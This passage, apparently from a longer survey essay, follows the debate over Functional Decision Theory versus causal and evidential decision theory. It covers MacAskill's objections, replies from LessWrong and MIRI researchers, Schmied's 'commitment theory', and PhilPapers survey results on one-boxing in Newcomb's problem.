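MacAskill imagined a physical condition, S, that makes people likely to take one box and also causes money to appear in the opaque box. On his reading, this is only a correlation, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. He then imagined that another agent inspects people for S and fills the box if she finds it. He expected FDT's supporters to call her a predictor and recommend one-boxing, and he thought it was arbitrary for the advice to change just because S now works through an agent. He also imagined a series of cases in which S itself gradually becomes more complicated and more like a predictor. At some point in the series, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one.

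Vaniver denied that FDT's advice changes when an agent inspects S. On the simplest graph of the case, S comes before the decision and doesn't depend on it, so FDT recommends taking two boxes whether or not an agent inspects S. Vaniver and Demski also pointed out that sudden changes are common in decision-making. If a hotel raises its price a penny at a time, at some point a guest will switch to its rival.

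The comparison with hotels is incomplete. When the guest switches, the two hotels are almost equally good. In MacAskill's series, one-boxing could go from being $1,000 worse to being $979,000 better in a single step. FDT's supporters could avoid this jump by letting agents be uncertain about dependence. Let d be the probability that the prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time if it does. One-boxing is then better by

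d × $979,000 − (1 − d) × $1,000,

which is zero when d is about 0.1%. As d rises, the advantage changes smoothly, and the agent switches when the two options are equally good, as the hotel guest does. But this works only if there is a fact about dependence for the agent to be uncertain about, and MacAskill's next objection was that there isn't.

### Two calculators

MacAskill described an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If foreigners use the sign the other way round, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. He held that physics doesn't settle which description is correct. In the same way, whether a predictor has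 run the agent's algorithm depends on how one interprets the predictor's symbols. FDT would then recommend taking one box on one interpretation and two on another.

MacAskill argued that on almost all philosophical accounts of when a physical process carries out a computation, a single process carries out many computations at once. Some part of the US economy might happen to have the same structure as the agent's decision procedure. If the agent supposed that her procedure returned a different output, she would then also have to suppose that the economy was different, even though it has nothing to do with her boxes.

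One reply was that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a consistent translation turns one into the other, and that this is all FDT requires. If a simulation answers "deux boîtes" whenever the agent answers "two boxes", the agent can compare the outcome in which both give that answer with the outcome in which both choose one box. Differences in speed or power use between the agent and the simulation don't matter if they don't affect the money. This reply answers the calculator example well, but it doesn't explain how to rule out accidental matches like the one in the economy.

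Demski called the problem a big challenge for FDT and agreed that a successful theory of computation should not find many algorithms in every process. He thought other questions needed such a theory too, such as whether an organism is suffering, which he believed depends on the computations it carries out. Readers who share this belief have a reason to hope that there is a fact about which algorithm a process runs, though MacAskill could reply that needing such a fact doesn't show that there is one.

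In his conclusion, MacAskill conceded that FDT's problems with nationality, sudden jumps and calculators might be solvable with a great deal of work. He saw little reason to try, because any version of FDT would still violate Guaranteed Payoffs.

### The same cases from 2021 to 2026

In November 2021 a user called Heighn replied to MacAskill in *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, first addressing the charge that FDT gives bizarre advice in Bomb. Much of the discussion that followed repeated earlier arguments. One commenter argued that seeing a bomb doesn't prove there is a bomb, since a person in a hypothetical may see a green sky although the real sky is blue. In 2019 the user dxu had made much the same argument about Schwarz's blackmail victim.

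The argument became heated again in June 2026 with *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, though neither the essay nor the replies made new points. The essayist had debated FDT with many people in the Bay Area and quoted MacAskill's Bomb and calculator examples. One commenter compared Bomb to defending a terrible lottery by stipulating that the buyer holds the winning ticket, which is close to Demski's point about the gambler. Another replied that someone who knows her ticket will win should buy it, and that the agent in Bomb can see the bomb. The essayist added that a single wrong answer refutes a theory of rational choice, however rare the case.

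The appeal to rarity doesn't work against another of the essayist's cases. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor simulates each sleeper. He wakes a sleeper only if he predicts that, thirty years later, she will painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. He is right 99.9% of the time. A policy of cutting is better as long as being awake is worth slightly more to her than her leg, so under FDT she should cut it off after thirty years awake. Of the people who follow this policy, 99.9% wake up and lose a leg, whereas a follower of FDT in Bomb almost never meets the bomb.

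The case is Parfit's hitchhiker with a leg in place of the $1,000, and it shows that MacAskill's objection doesn't need an astronomically unlikely event. One commenter accepted that she should cut off her leg but wasn't sure of having the courage to do it. The essayist thought it was irrational for the hitchhiker to pay, too, but granted that a stranded man would want to bind himself to paying.

The debate also improved the description of Bomb. In 2019 a commenter had complained that the case was circular, because the predictor must know what the agent will read before predicting what she will do. In 2026 another commenter made this more precise. An accurate simulation has to include the note, so the predictor must write the note before she knows the simulated agent's choice, and the note then carries no information about the bomb. The same commenter found a way to repair the story:

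1. The predictor simulates the agent reading a note that says there is a bomb in Left.
2. If the simulated agent takes Right, the predictor plants the bomb and leaves the note.
3. If she takes Left, the note would be false. The predictor tries the simulation again without it and acts on the result.

A follower of FDT takes Left in both simulations, so she finds the note only if the predictor has made a mistake. The commenter still rejected MacAskill's conclusion but now accepted that his case was coherent.

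### Attempts to define dependence without correlation

The essayist's longest argument developed MacAskill's complaint about the promissory note. One way for an agent to suppose that her algorithm returns "one box" is to ask what she would expect if she learned that it did. The essayist argued that this turns FDT into updateless EDT. Suppose a gene makes people likely to take both boxes, and the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who has it. An agent who reasons this way would take one box, because learning that her algorithm returns "one box" would tell her that she probably lacks the gene. But her choice has no effect on her genes, so FDT is supposed to recommend taking both boxes.

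One possible repair to FDT is to count only what the agent would learn about other algorithms. The essayist gave a counterexample in which an algorithm checks people for a lesion and makes those who have it both sicker and more likely to smoke. The repaired theory would tell people not to smoke, which is the advice FDT's supporters object to in EDT. They therefore need a kind of dependence between algorithms that is more than correlation and ignores irrelevant similarities, such as a shared taste in jokes. MacAskill had said that FDT lacked an account of dependence, and the essayist added a reason why the easiest account fails. Some readers may not mind the result, since MacDermott and colleagues regard updateless EDT as probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

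MacAskill's most original argument starts from a principle called "Equivalent predictions": if two methods of prediction always give the same answer, it shouldn't matter to the agent which one the predictor used. Suppose a gene matches people's choices 99.9% of the time. One predictor tests for the gene. Another simulates the agent, and the simulation goes wrong in exactly the cases where the gene and the choice don't match. The two predictors always agree, yet MacAskill thought FDT recommends taking both boxes with the first and only one with the second.

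Several commenters found the same mistake. The second predictor's errors are tied to the gene, so her prediction is tied to it too:

| | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | simulation wrong: predicts two boxes | simulation right: predicts two boxes |
| Lacks the gene | simulation right: predicts one box | simulation wrong: predicts one box |

In each row, the prediction is the same whatever the agent does. FDT therefore recommends taking both boxes with either predictor, as the principle requires. The essayist apparently accepted the correction, since the Substack version of the essay drops the argument, although its summary of FDT's problems still mentions it.

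A weaker version of the objection might hold if the two methods agree about every actual person but would have disagreed if someone had chosen differently. FDT would then treat the predictors differently and violate the principle. But FDT's supporters could answer that the predictor's method matters because they care about what the prediction would have been if the person had chosen differently.

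The most constructive reply came from a LessWrong commenter who showed how an agent might prove dependence without using statistics. The commenter imagined playing a prisoner's dilemma against a twin. The agent is in a red room and her twin is in a blue one. Her program is in the programming language C, and his is in a version of C with capital and small letters swapped. She reasons as follows:

1. Suppose FDT cooperates in her situation. There is then a valid record of the computation that leads to "cooperate".
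2. If she exchanges "red" and "blue" throughout the record, it is still valid. It now describes an agent in a blue room whose twin is in a red one.
3. Translating a program from one language to the other doesn't change its behaviour, so her twin cooperates too.

The same reasoning shows that if she defects, he defects. She therefore compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates. This answers the calculator example better than most replies do, because she never has to decide whether the two programs are "really" the same algorithm. The argument resembles the FairBot proof. It works only when an agent can prove that two programs match, and an agent can't prove this about a predictor that has only a rough model of a human being.

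Other replies had the same limitation. One commenter pointed out that two different methods of sorting a list provably give the same result, so people can sometimes know that two algorithms agree without relying on statistics. Another replied that no general method can decide whether two programs always agree, and that FDT needs something even harder, an account of dependence between programs that sometimes disagree. A reader of the Substack version suggested using the philosopher David Chalmers's theory of when a physical system carries out a computation. On this theory, the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels. The reader also doubted that anything in the economy matches a human brain closely enough to cause the problem MacAskill feared. The suggestion to use Chalmers's theory goes further than the 2019 replies because one could test the theory against MacAskill's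 examples, though the discussion didn't develop it in detail.

Levinstein also joined the debate, saying he had found FDT a fun view but had put most of his credence in CDT when he wrote the paper with Soares. He said he now puts most of it in EDT because Arif Ahmed is very persuasive.

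## Do the two sides disagree, or ask different questions?

In his 2019 critique, MacAskill suggested that FDT's supporters and its academic critics might be talking about different things. Philosophers usually offer CDT and EDT as criteria of rightness, meaning claims about what makes an act rational. FDT might instead describe a good decision procedure, a method for an agent to follow. In that case, MacAskill wrote, it was odd for Yudkowsky and Soares to compare the three theories as rivals.

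Moral philosophers draw the same distinction for utilitarianism. A utilitarian may believe that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, yet advise people not to calculate happiness before they act, because the calculation takes time and effort and others react badly to people who make it. Philosophers call a criterion self-effacing if, by its own standard, people should not use it as a procedure for making decisions.

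MacAskill proposed a view he called global CDT, which keeps CDT as the criterion but applies it to agents as well as acts. The best act, rule, disposition or personality is the one that would cause the best results. In Newcomb's problem, the best act is to take both boxes. But the agent's disposition affects the prediction, so the best disposition is one that leads the agent to take only one box, which is not the best act.

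Global CDT gives much, but not all, of FDT's practical advice without adopting its account of rational acts. Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, objected that global CDT fails in counterfactual mugging with a deterministic coin, which could never have landed the other way. Suppose an agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed against her. A disposition to pay would have looked worthwhile before the toss, but now it can only cost her $100, so global CDT tells her not to adopt it. An updateless agent pays because she judges the policy by the probabilities she held before the toss.

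### Would anybody build a two-boxer?

In November 2019 a MIRI researcher took questions on the EA Forum under the title *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. One reader asked why academic experts seemed sceptical of MIRI's decision theories, and quoted the philosopher Hilary Greaves as saying that the literature on these theories lacked the precision and rigour of the literature on CDT and EDT.

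Shlegeris replied that he understood MacAskill's and Schwarz's criticisms but found them unpersuasive. He worried about disagreeing with the most obvious experts, though an interview with Paul Christiano, one of the four participants in MIRI's first workshop, had eased some of that worry. Christiano thought that people in both communities were unsure whether to reason causally or evidentially. The communities differed over updatelessness, but he attributed much of this to what they wanted from decision theory and how they used words like "right". He expected them to agree if asked what to program into an AI, and thought "CDT" would be an untenable answer.

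There is a good argument for this expectation, because building a machine is an act with consequences. Suppose a follower of CDT is designing a machine to play Newcomb's problem for her, and the predictor will examine the machine before filling the boxes. Her design affects what the predictor puts in the boxes, so under CDT she should build a one-boxer.

Shlegeris wondered whether Christiano was being too generous to philosophers, and asked to hear from sceptics. The commenter bmg, who was fairly sympathetic to CDT, said he would not build an AI that always followed it and knew of no CDT supporter who would, though he admitted he was generalising from a few people. Christiano had also said philosophers don't think much about the question, so the evidence for a consensus was thin.

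Later in the thread bmg became less sure that the theories agree even about design. He compared two situations in the twin's dilemma:

- A designer is building both twins and wants both to do well. If she makes them cooperate, they get $2 million between them. If she makes them defect, they get $2,000. CDT tells her to make them cooperate.
- One twin already exists and can rewrite its own code. Rewriting itself to cooperate would not change the other twin, and would cost it $1,000 whatever the other does. CDT tells it to go on defecting.

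The second case matters for any system that can modify itself. People on LessWrong call the procedure that a CDT agent would choose to become "son-of-CDT". Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that it is an ugly compromise because it takes account of predictions made after the rewrite, which the rewrite can affect, but ignores those made before it. His example was an agent who switches at 20 and later has to decide whether to vote. She would coordinate with her friends because of the summer they spent together after her birthday, but not because of the childhood they shared. To bmg, even this overstated how much she would coordinate, because rewriting herself doesn't change her friends.

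Bensinger also cited a blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein in which a CDT agent loses money to the blackmailer, and would still lose money under any decision procedure it would rewrite itself to use. The claim that everyone would build the same machine is therefore strongest when the machine is designed before any copying or prediction takes place.

### Bensinger's case for a single question

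Bensinger denied that the two groups were asking different questions. He thought a good decision is good for the same reasons in a brain as in a computer, just as arithmetic is the same for people and calculators. If someone learned to copy human minds into computers, followers of CDT could face a real twin's dilemma, and by their theory they should defect. He took Dai and others to be making claims about how people should choose, which contradict what causal decision theorists say.

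Bensinger also denied that MIRI studied decision theory mainly to find a theory to install in machines, or because it feared someone would install CDT. MIRI's researchers thought the strange advice of CDT and EDT revealed a gap in everyone's understanding of how decisions work. They cared most about the criterion of rightness, and Bensinger cited FDT's name as a sign of this. The theory is "functional" because it concerns which output an agent gives for each input, not the steps that produce it. He added that academics describe procedures too, as Joyce and Arntzenius did for Death in Damascus.

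On this account, MIRI belonged to the tradition that Greene calls success-first, which judges decision theories by how well their followers do. Bensinger conceded that the FDT paper explained this poorly, because its authors were AI researchers who knew the philosophical literature less well. His account implies that the two sides really disagree, but it also gives MIRI a more academic aim than some of its own papers do. Soares and Fallenstein had started from the needs of people who build machines.

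### Can a correct theory advise against itself?

To locate the disagreement, bmg set out the argument against CDT in steps:

1. Over a lifetime, agents who use CDT as their procedure earn less than agents who use certain other procedures.
2. Agents should use whichever procedure earns them the most.
3. Agents should therefore not use CDT as their procedure.
4. If agents should not use a theory as their procedure, it is not the correct criterion of rightness.
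5. CDT is therefore not the correct criterion of rightness.

A defender of CDT can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth, which bmg called "No Self-Effacement". Few philosophers think that self-effacement refutes utilitarianism, and bmg saw no reason to treat decision theory differently. He was more attached to a principle he called "Don't Make Things Worse", under which it is never rational to do something that will definitely make things worse. This is close to MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs. CDT satisfies the principle but is self-effacing, while the criterion behind UDT violates it. He thought that in a variant of Bomb with a million dollars at stake, it could be rational to take a pill that would make him someone who sets off the bomb, but irrational to set it off.

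A commenter, ESRogs, doubted that the intuition behind "Don't Make Things Worse" was specifically about acts. It is just as plausible that a rational person would not do something that definitely makes things worse, but CDT advises people to become agents who sometimes do that. If the intuition is partly about people and policies, it supports CDT less than bmg claimed. bmg replied that his own intuition was about acts, and he had no further argument to offer.

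Bensinger thought self-effacement was a secondary issue, because the main argument for FDT was that it gets its followers more utility. But, as bmg pointed out, the theories disagree about how to calculate the expected value of adopting a procedure. If the calculation counts only what adopting the procedure would cause, son-of-CDT is the best procedure by definition. Another procedure may do better if the calculation also includes choices that match the agent's own but aren't caused by it. Bensinger suggested comparing actual average results, but bmg objected that a lucky gambler hasn't chosen well. Averaging over many agents would remove the luck, but someone would then have to decide which agents and situations to include, which was the problem Schwarz had with the same test.

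ESRogs asked whether anything was left to argue about once people agreed that CDT never makes things worse and that UDT is the better general policy. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can meet every condition we might reasonably want, and perhaps no criterion of rationality can either. In reply, bmg described someone who believes both that a politician is incompetent and that he is successfully carrying out an evil plan. When she notices the conflict, she gives up one of those beliefs but still believes the politician exists. Still, bmg allowed that there might be no correct criterion, in which case academic decision theorists have been studying a question without an answer.

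### Three axes in the 2021 chat

The diagnosis assumes that FDT's supporters agree on what FDT is meant to answer. The *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* makes this doubtful. Carlsmith began by asking for a case where FDT and updateless EDT give different advice. His reading of FDT as updateless CDT relied on two distinctions: causal or evidential, and updateful or updateless. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI added a third, and the group arrived at these axes:

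- **Algorithm or physical object.** The agent may think of herself as one body making one choice, or as a computation that may be running in several places.
- **Conditionals or counterfactuals.** She may condition on her choice, as in EDT, or intervene on it, as in CDT.
- **Updateless or updateful.** She may judge her options by her prior or by what she now knows.

Garrabrant thought the heart of the FDT paper was the first axis, and that most decision theorists had never considered seeing themselves as algorithms. This raises a question about what the agent is, not about which machine to build or about acts and policies. An academic who reads FDT as a causal theory of policies will miss that question.

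Carlsmith asked whether thinking of oneself as an algorithm just means evaluating policies. Demski said not quite, since an agent cannot change her whole algorithm. He split the first axis into three positions, in which an agent evaluates what one instance of her does, what all her instances do, or her whole policy. An agent who evaluates what all her instances do gets the original Newcomb's problem right, but may be confused by the version with transparent boxes, where the predictor responds to what she would do on seeing the money.

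MIRI's researchers agreed about the first axis but not about the other two:

| | Algorithm? | Conditionals or counterfactuals? | Updateless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, on what the FDT paper intended | yes | left open | yes |
| Garrabrant | yes | conditionals for an ideal reasoner, though the question may not make sense | yes for an ideal reasoner |
| Demski | yes | still under debate | still under debate |

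Demski had sometimes thought that updatelessness was doomed and that agents needed some other reason to pay in counterfactual mugging. He asked which prior an updateless agent should use, and whether realistic agents have a prior at all. Garrabrant leaned towards updateless EDT for an ideal reasoner, but warned that an agent who pretends to be ideal could cause a catastrophe.

They also differed over how often EDT and CDT recommend different actions. Garrabrant thought such cases, like the termite letter, were easy to find if the agent updates. Demski thought they were harder to find than people realise. On his account, followers of both theories learn from experience to take one box if the predictor knows the agent's choice better than she does, and two boxes otherwise. His argument depends on a debatable assumption about how a CDT agent learns what causes what.

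Dai disagreed with the paper more than any of them did. Bensinger relayed Soares's recollection that Dai had declined to be a co-author, partly because he didn't accept the paper's emphasis on causal graphs. Dai hoped for a theory in which an agent uncertain about logic conditions on its choice, the way a follower of EDT conditions on evidence.

### How many votes does one voter control?

Demski said that nearly everyone who had thought much about the subject agreed that you control the policy of agents who "sufficiently resemble" you. Beckstead asked how he could work out, even in principle, how many extra votes his preferred presidential candidate gets if he votes for her (the standard answer is one).

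Demski would ask how strongly other people's choices correlate with his, and how much stronger the correlation becomes if he sets aside some of what he knows. He called the second step ad hoc. In practice he expected the answer to stay close to one, since few voters base their vote on such reasoning, though he suspected this was an underestimate.

One reader of the published chat proposed a simpler case with ten voters and two candidates, A and B. There is a 50% chance that each voter has a 60% probability of choosing A, and a 50% chance that each has a 40% probability. The reader left the sum undone, but it is short:

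- If you vote for A, the chance that the electorate favours A rises to 60%. You should expect 9 × (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 4.68 of the other nine votes to go to A.
- If you vote for B, that chance falls to 40%, and you should expect 9 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 4.32 of them to go to A.

Your choice is therefore evidence of 0.36 extra votes among the others. This answers Beckstead for EDT, but FDT needs a different number. The others' votes don't depend on the output of your decision procedure if the voters resemble each other because they watched the same advertisements, but may depend on it entirely if they all reason as you do. Nobody in the chat had a way to separate these two sources of resemblance, so Beckstead got only a partial answer.

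### Commitment theory

In July 2026 Schmied tried to use this diagnosis to reconcile the two sides. He asked readers to suppose that the LessWrong writers had never been doing decision theory, and called their subject "commitment theory" instead. Both sides agree that it can help to bind oneself before meeting a blackmailer or a driver in the desert. Nobody can foresee every such situation, so Schmied recommended one general promise, "the great commitment", to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. One can make this promise before working out its details, and on this view UDT and its variants are attempts to work out what it covers.

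A person who keeps this promise acts almost exactly as FDT recommends. She doesn't have to believe that paying the driver is rational, only that she is someone who pays. Schmied compared the promise to deciding in the evening to get up early, which can get a person out of bed even when she no longer feels like it. Some readers doubted that the promise would hold under pressure. One reader said he would pay a few hundred dollars to honour a commitment his past self would have made, but would not burn to death for it.

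Easwaran commented on Schmied's Substack that CDT and FDT are both right but address different questions. CDT is about what an act would bring about, and FDT is about what a decision algorithm would bring about. People expect the best algorithm to produce the best act, and in his view Newcomb problems show that it doesn't. He compared this to the conflict between evaluating each act by its results, as in act utilitarianism, and evaluating the rules behind the acts, as in rule utilitarianism.

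Yudkowsky replied that this was a common misunderstanding. In FDT, he said, the algorithm is fixed, and the agent evaluates its possible outputs while determining which one to return. The agent does not compare algorithms as though it could swap one for another. This fits FDT's formula, which recommends an act in the situation at hand, as CDT does. Schmied also told Easwaran that FDT's supporters make a much stranger claim than he allowed, which is that the act that looks irrational is the correct one.

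The correction shows that Easwaran misdescribed FDT, but it doesn't refute his view that there are two things to evaluate. He could say that one question is about the agent's act and the other is about the output of her decision procedure. Yudkowsky would answer that the agent settles both at once, so there is no separate act for CDT to be right about.

Yudkowsky also objected that a CDT agent who makes the great commitment becomes son-of-CDT, not a follower of FDT, and loses every race to commit first. Schmied had already replied in a footnote that son-of-CDT and FDT differ only if somebody predicted the agent accurately before she made the commitment, and he thought that practically nobody has predicted a human being that well. This reply is plausible for people but weaker for programs, since someone may have kept a copy of a program's earlier code.

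Another commenter thought the proposal gave up everything interesting about FDT. Standard decision theory already covers the case where an agent first commits to an algorithm and then follows it. FDT's distinctive claim was that rationality requires an agent to reason this way even if she has made no commitment.

### Who gets to use the word "rational"?

Dai objected from the other side. He thought winning the argument over what "rational" means mattered more than making FDT's advice palatable, partly because he had little idea what concrete advice FDT gives. He saw no sense in conceding that people should force their future selves to be irrational while a more elegant theory might still be possible, on which one does what is rational at all times. He considered finding such a theory a core goal of the LessWrong work.

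Schmied answered that his framing was mainly a way to start a conversation and he did not ultimately accept it himself. Rationality might also have two parts, one about decisions and one about commitments. Dai feared that this would win more support in the short run but cause more confusion later. When he asked whether the approach had worked on anybody, Schmied said he hadn't yet had a chance to try it in person.

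### A blackmailed machine with no past

Later that month, Schmied (2026) argued for a different diagnosis in *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*. In the paper's example, a near-perfect predictor blackmails an AI the moment it is created, threatening to reveal an embarrassing fact about it unless it pays $100. Making the threat costs the predictor a little, so he wouldn't have made it unless he predicted that the AI would pay. The AI has had no chance to promise anything or rewrite itself, so commitment theory cannot help it. Under FDT, it should still refuse.

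Schmied saw three ways to make sense of this advice, assuming that the predictor works without a detailed simulation:

- There are other branches of reality, and by refusing the AI spares its counterparts there a threat.
- There is a single reality, and by refusing the AI makes it so that the threat never happened.
- The AI may be an abstract computation, whose result determines whether anyone gets blackmailed in the physical world.

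He sympathized with all three, but pointed out that they are claims about what exists that most people don't accept. Yudkowsky and Soares had left such claims out of their paper, and he thought the omission had confused readers, including the paper's referees. In 2019 Shlegeris had similarly guessed that the two groups differed over whether the real things are equations or tables and chairs.

Dai agreed that the paper had played this down. His first post on UDT openly treated the agent as a program that cares about what happens in other programs and mathematical structures, whether or not they exist physically. But he thought it was unclear which metaphysics would help with uncertainty about logic. One can believe that all possible worlds exist, but it seems to make no sense to say that impossible ones do.

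One commenter denied that FDT needs any unusual metaphysics. A person can believe in one ordinary world and still think that an act is good if it belongs to the strategy that wins most. Schmied asked in what sense refusing wins for the newly created AI, which ends up worse off. The commenter replied that refusing has the best predicted results when one varies the strategy in the AI's own model of the world. This may avoid the metaphysics, but it doesn't explain why an agent who has already received the threat should judge its act in that way, which is what philosophers who favour CDT had been asking.

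### The traveller at the cash machine

Parfit's hitchhiker shows what would remain in dispute if both sides accepted that acts and procedures raise separate questions. Supporters of CDT and FDT can agree that, before the driver arrives, a traveller should become someone who pays, if she can, and that an engineer who builds a robot for the desert should build one that pays. They can also agree that a traveller who has reached town will be $1,000 richer if she keeps the money, and that the driver can't take her back.

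Suppose, however, that the traveller has never thought about such cases. The driver took her for someone who pays, and now she is standing at the cash machine, wondering what to do. According to CDT she should keep the money, and according to FDT she should pay. We could replace "rational" with two words, one for the best act and one for the act that the best policy requires. Both sides would then agree that keeping the money is the best act and that the best policy requires paying. But she can't do both, and she still wouldn't know which to choose.

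If there is no single correct criterion, as ESRogs thinks possible, the agent can choose by whichever standard she cares about, and the two sides have nothing left to settle. If there is one, as bmg thinks likely, the two sides give opposite answers to the same question. Dai and Bensinger also treat the question as having an answer, but they think the answer is to pay. Saying that the two sides ask different questions therefore ends the dispute only for people who doubt that "rational" means anything beyond the two standards.

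Less remains open for an engineer whose robot cannot reconsider, because her design has already settled whether the robot pays, and it makes no further choice in town. If the robot can reconsider, it is in the traveller's position, and the engineer has to decide what it should conclude there.

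## Surveys, citations and reference works as measures of change

Nearly all the people quoted so far had a strong interest in decision theory before the two groups met. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, polled a much wider group of philosophers about Newcomb's problem in November 2009, nine months after LessWrong began, and again in the autumn of 2020, two years after the last workshop on MIRI's list. The time between the two surveys covers almost the whole period of the conferences and workshops.

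### Two surveys, eleven years apart

*What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2014) reports a survey of faculty members at 99 leading departments, most of them in English-speaking countries. Of the 1,972 people invited, 931 (47.2%) took part. One of the thirty questions was "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" Of the respondents, 31.4% accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 21.3% one box. The other 47.4% included philosophers who were undecided, didn't know the problem well enough or skipped the question.

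In 2020 PhilPapers invited 7,685 philosophers from many more departments and countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39.0% favored two boxes in Newcomb's problem and 31.2% favored one box. These percentages cover only 1,071 people, because the other 714 skipped the question or said they weren't familiar enough with it. That was more than for any of the other 39 main questions, including the one about God, which only 15 passed over.

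It would be easy to conclude that support for one-boxing had risen from 21% to 31%, but most of that increase comes from the way PhilPapers counted. The 2009 figures include people who skipped the question, and the 2020 figures leave them out. With everyone included, one box got 18.7% in 2020. PhilPapers also made two fairer comparisons, one between similar departments and one between the answers that the same people gave in both years:

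| | One box, 2009 | One box, 2020 | Two boxes, 2009 | Two boxes, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable departments | 21.3% | 20.1% | 31.4% | 31.2% |
| Same people | 23.1% | 21.7% | 35.0% | 33.5% |

Support for both answers fell slightly, and the gap between them hardly changed. This rules out a large movement towards one-boxing in these departments, but not a small one. Only 648 of the 2,407 philosophers in the comparable departments took part in 2020. Even if they were a random sample, chance alone could shift the one-boxing share by three or four percentage points, or 70 to 100 philosophers, so the survey could not detect a few dozen converts.

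The result is also weak evidence against the LessWrong arguments in particular, because philosophers seldom change their minds. Among the people who answered both surveys, most positions on most questions gained or lost less than two percentage points. The 2020 survey opened only five months after the *Journal of Philosophy* published Levinstein and Soares's paper on FDT, so it provides almost no evidence about that paper's effect.

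### Specialists, students and LessWrong readers

Two-boxing is most popular among the philosophers who know the problem best. A LessWrong post, *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, set the 2009 results for students, faculty and specialists beside LessWrong's own survey of 2012. Another post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, gives percentages for 48 decision theorists in 2020, which correspond to the numbers in the last row here:

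| Group | One box | Two boxes | Two-boxers among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong readers, 2012 | 726 | 78 | 10% |
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 40 | 35 | 47% |
| Philosophy faculty, 2009 | 198 | 292 | 60% |
| Decision theory specialists, 2009 | 8 | 19 | 70% |
| Decision theory specialists, 2020 | 10 | 35 | 78% |

The specialists seem to have moved further from LessWrong's view, but the numbers are tiny and the 2020 group came from a wider range of departments. Comparable departments had only 22 specialists in 2020, of whom 5 chose one box and 16 chose two. If they had divided in the same proportions as the specialists of 2009, about 15 would have chosen two boxes, so the apparent shift amounts to about one person.

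The pattern across the groups may arise because studying decision theory persuades people to take both boxes, or because people who already find two-boxing convincing are more likely to specialise in it. The LessWrong post's author also suspected that LessWrong readers had heard mainly one side, since almost every post on decision theory there argued for one-boxing or assumed it. Several commenters credited Yudkowsky's influence. One proposed a control group of people similar to LessWrong readers who had never read about the problem on the site, which would have separated the effect of the posts from the effect of the kind of person who reads them.

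The readers were also unusually confident. In a separate poll by the same author, 77% of respondents were at least 80% confident in one-boxing, and a majority were at least 99% confident.

Other groups fall between LessWrong readers and philosophers. Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein collected all the polls on the problem they could find. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, a LessWrong summary of their work, reports that philosophers usually favoured two boxes by a substantial but not overwhelming majority, while most other groups leaned towards one. LessWrong readers therefore differ from the public mainly in having a larger majority for one box, and a newcomer who prefers one box needn't have got the idea from MIRI.

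In a prediction that bears on MIRI's influence, the post's author said that graduate students who read the computer science literature on programs that can see each other's code, including the FairBot paper, would probably shift towards one-boxing. But the author doubted that even new specialists would go from favouring two boxes by nearly three to one to favouring one box by nine to one. In 2020 specialists still preferred two boxes by more than three to one. This doesn't refute the prediction, because nobody asked them what they had read.

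### What a vote for one box means

Suppose that a hundred followers of EDT had read Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and adopted FDT. Their answers to the PhilPapers question would have stayed the same, since both theories recommend taking one box. To tell the theories apart, a survey would also have to ask about cases where they disagree, such as the transparent boxes and the termite letter:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Termite letter |
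|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | refuse |
| EDT | one box | two boxes | pay |
| FDT | one box | one box | refuse |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | refuse |

Updateless EDT recommends not paying because a policy of paying sometimes costs $1,000 and does not make termites any less likely beforehand. Three questions would therefore separate FDT from CDT and ordinary EDT, but not from updateless EDT, which MacDermott and colleagues consider an adequate substitute for FDT.

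Some evidence suggests that many one-boxers do not follow EDT. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, he found that few of the one-boxers reasoned evidentially, which he hadn't realised in earlier years. After some discussion, many agreed that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent. They argued for committing oneself to one-boxing, which resembles the case for choosing a policy. This was one class with one teacher, but it suggests that people can arrive at something like the updateless answer without adopting a theory from MIRI.

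A follower of CDT may also answer "one box" to hedge, as in the evidentialist's wager. With the standard prizes, she need only give EDT a probability of just over 0.1% for one-boxing to be the better hedge. The LessWrong post had raised hedging as a possible explanation for the site's results, but readers' high confidence in one-boxing gave this idea little support.

The wording also doesn't distinguish acts from procedures. Someone who thinks a machine should take one box, but a person already facing the boxes should take both, has to give a single answer. She will probably answer "two boxes", although she agrees with MIRI about what to build.

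Even a clear shift in survey answers would not reveal its cause. If Levinstein had answered the survey question before and after he moved from CDT to EDT, it would have looked as if MIRI had persuaded him, although he credits Ahmed.

### Four entries in a bibliography

Citations can show that a philosopher knew about a theory, even if she rejected it. Ahmed edited *Newcomb's Problem* (Cambridge University Press, 2018), the collection in which Greene's chapter appeared. The book's shared bibliography has about 240 entries, and four are by MIRI's researchers: Yudkowsky's manuscript on TDT, Soares and Fallenstein's 2015 paper, and drafts of the two papers on FDT. David Lewis has ten entries and James Joyce has eight. The bibliography doesn't include the FairBot paper or anything by Wei Dai, whose theory appeared only in forum posts.

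FDT thus appeared in a specialist academic collection before any philosophy journal had published a paper on it. The bibliography lists Fallenstein as a co-author of both drafts, though the public versions of 2017 don't, so whoever supplied the entries had probably seen earlier drafts. That person could well have been Greene, who cited FDT from manuscripts, but the shared bibliography doesn't record which contributor used which work.

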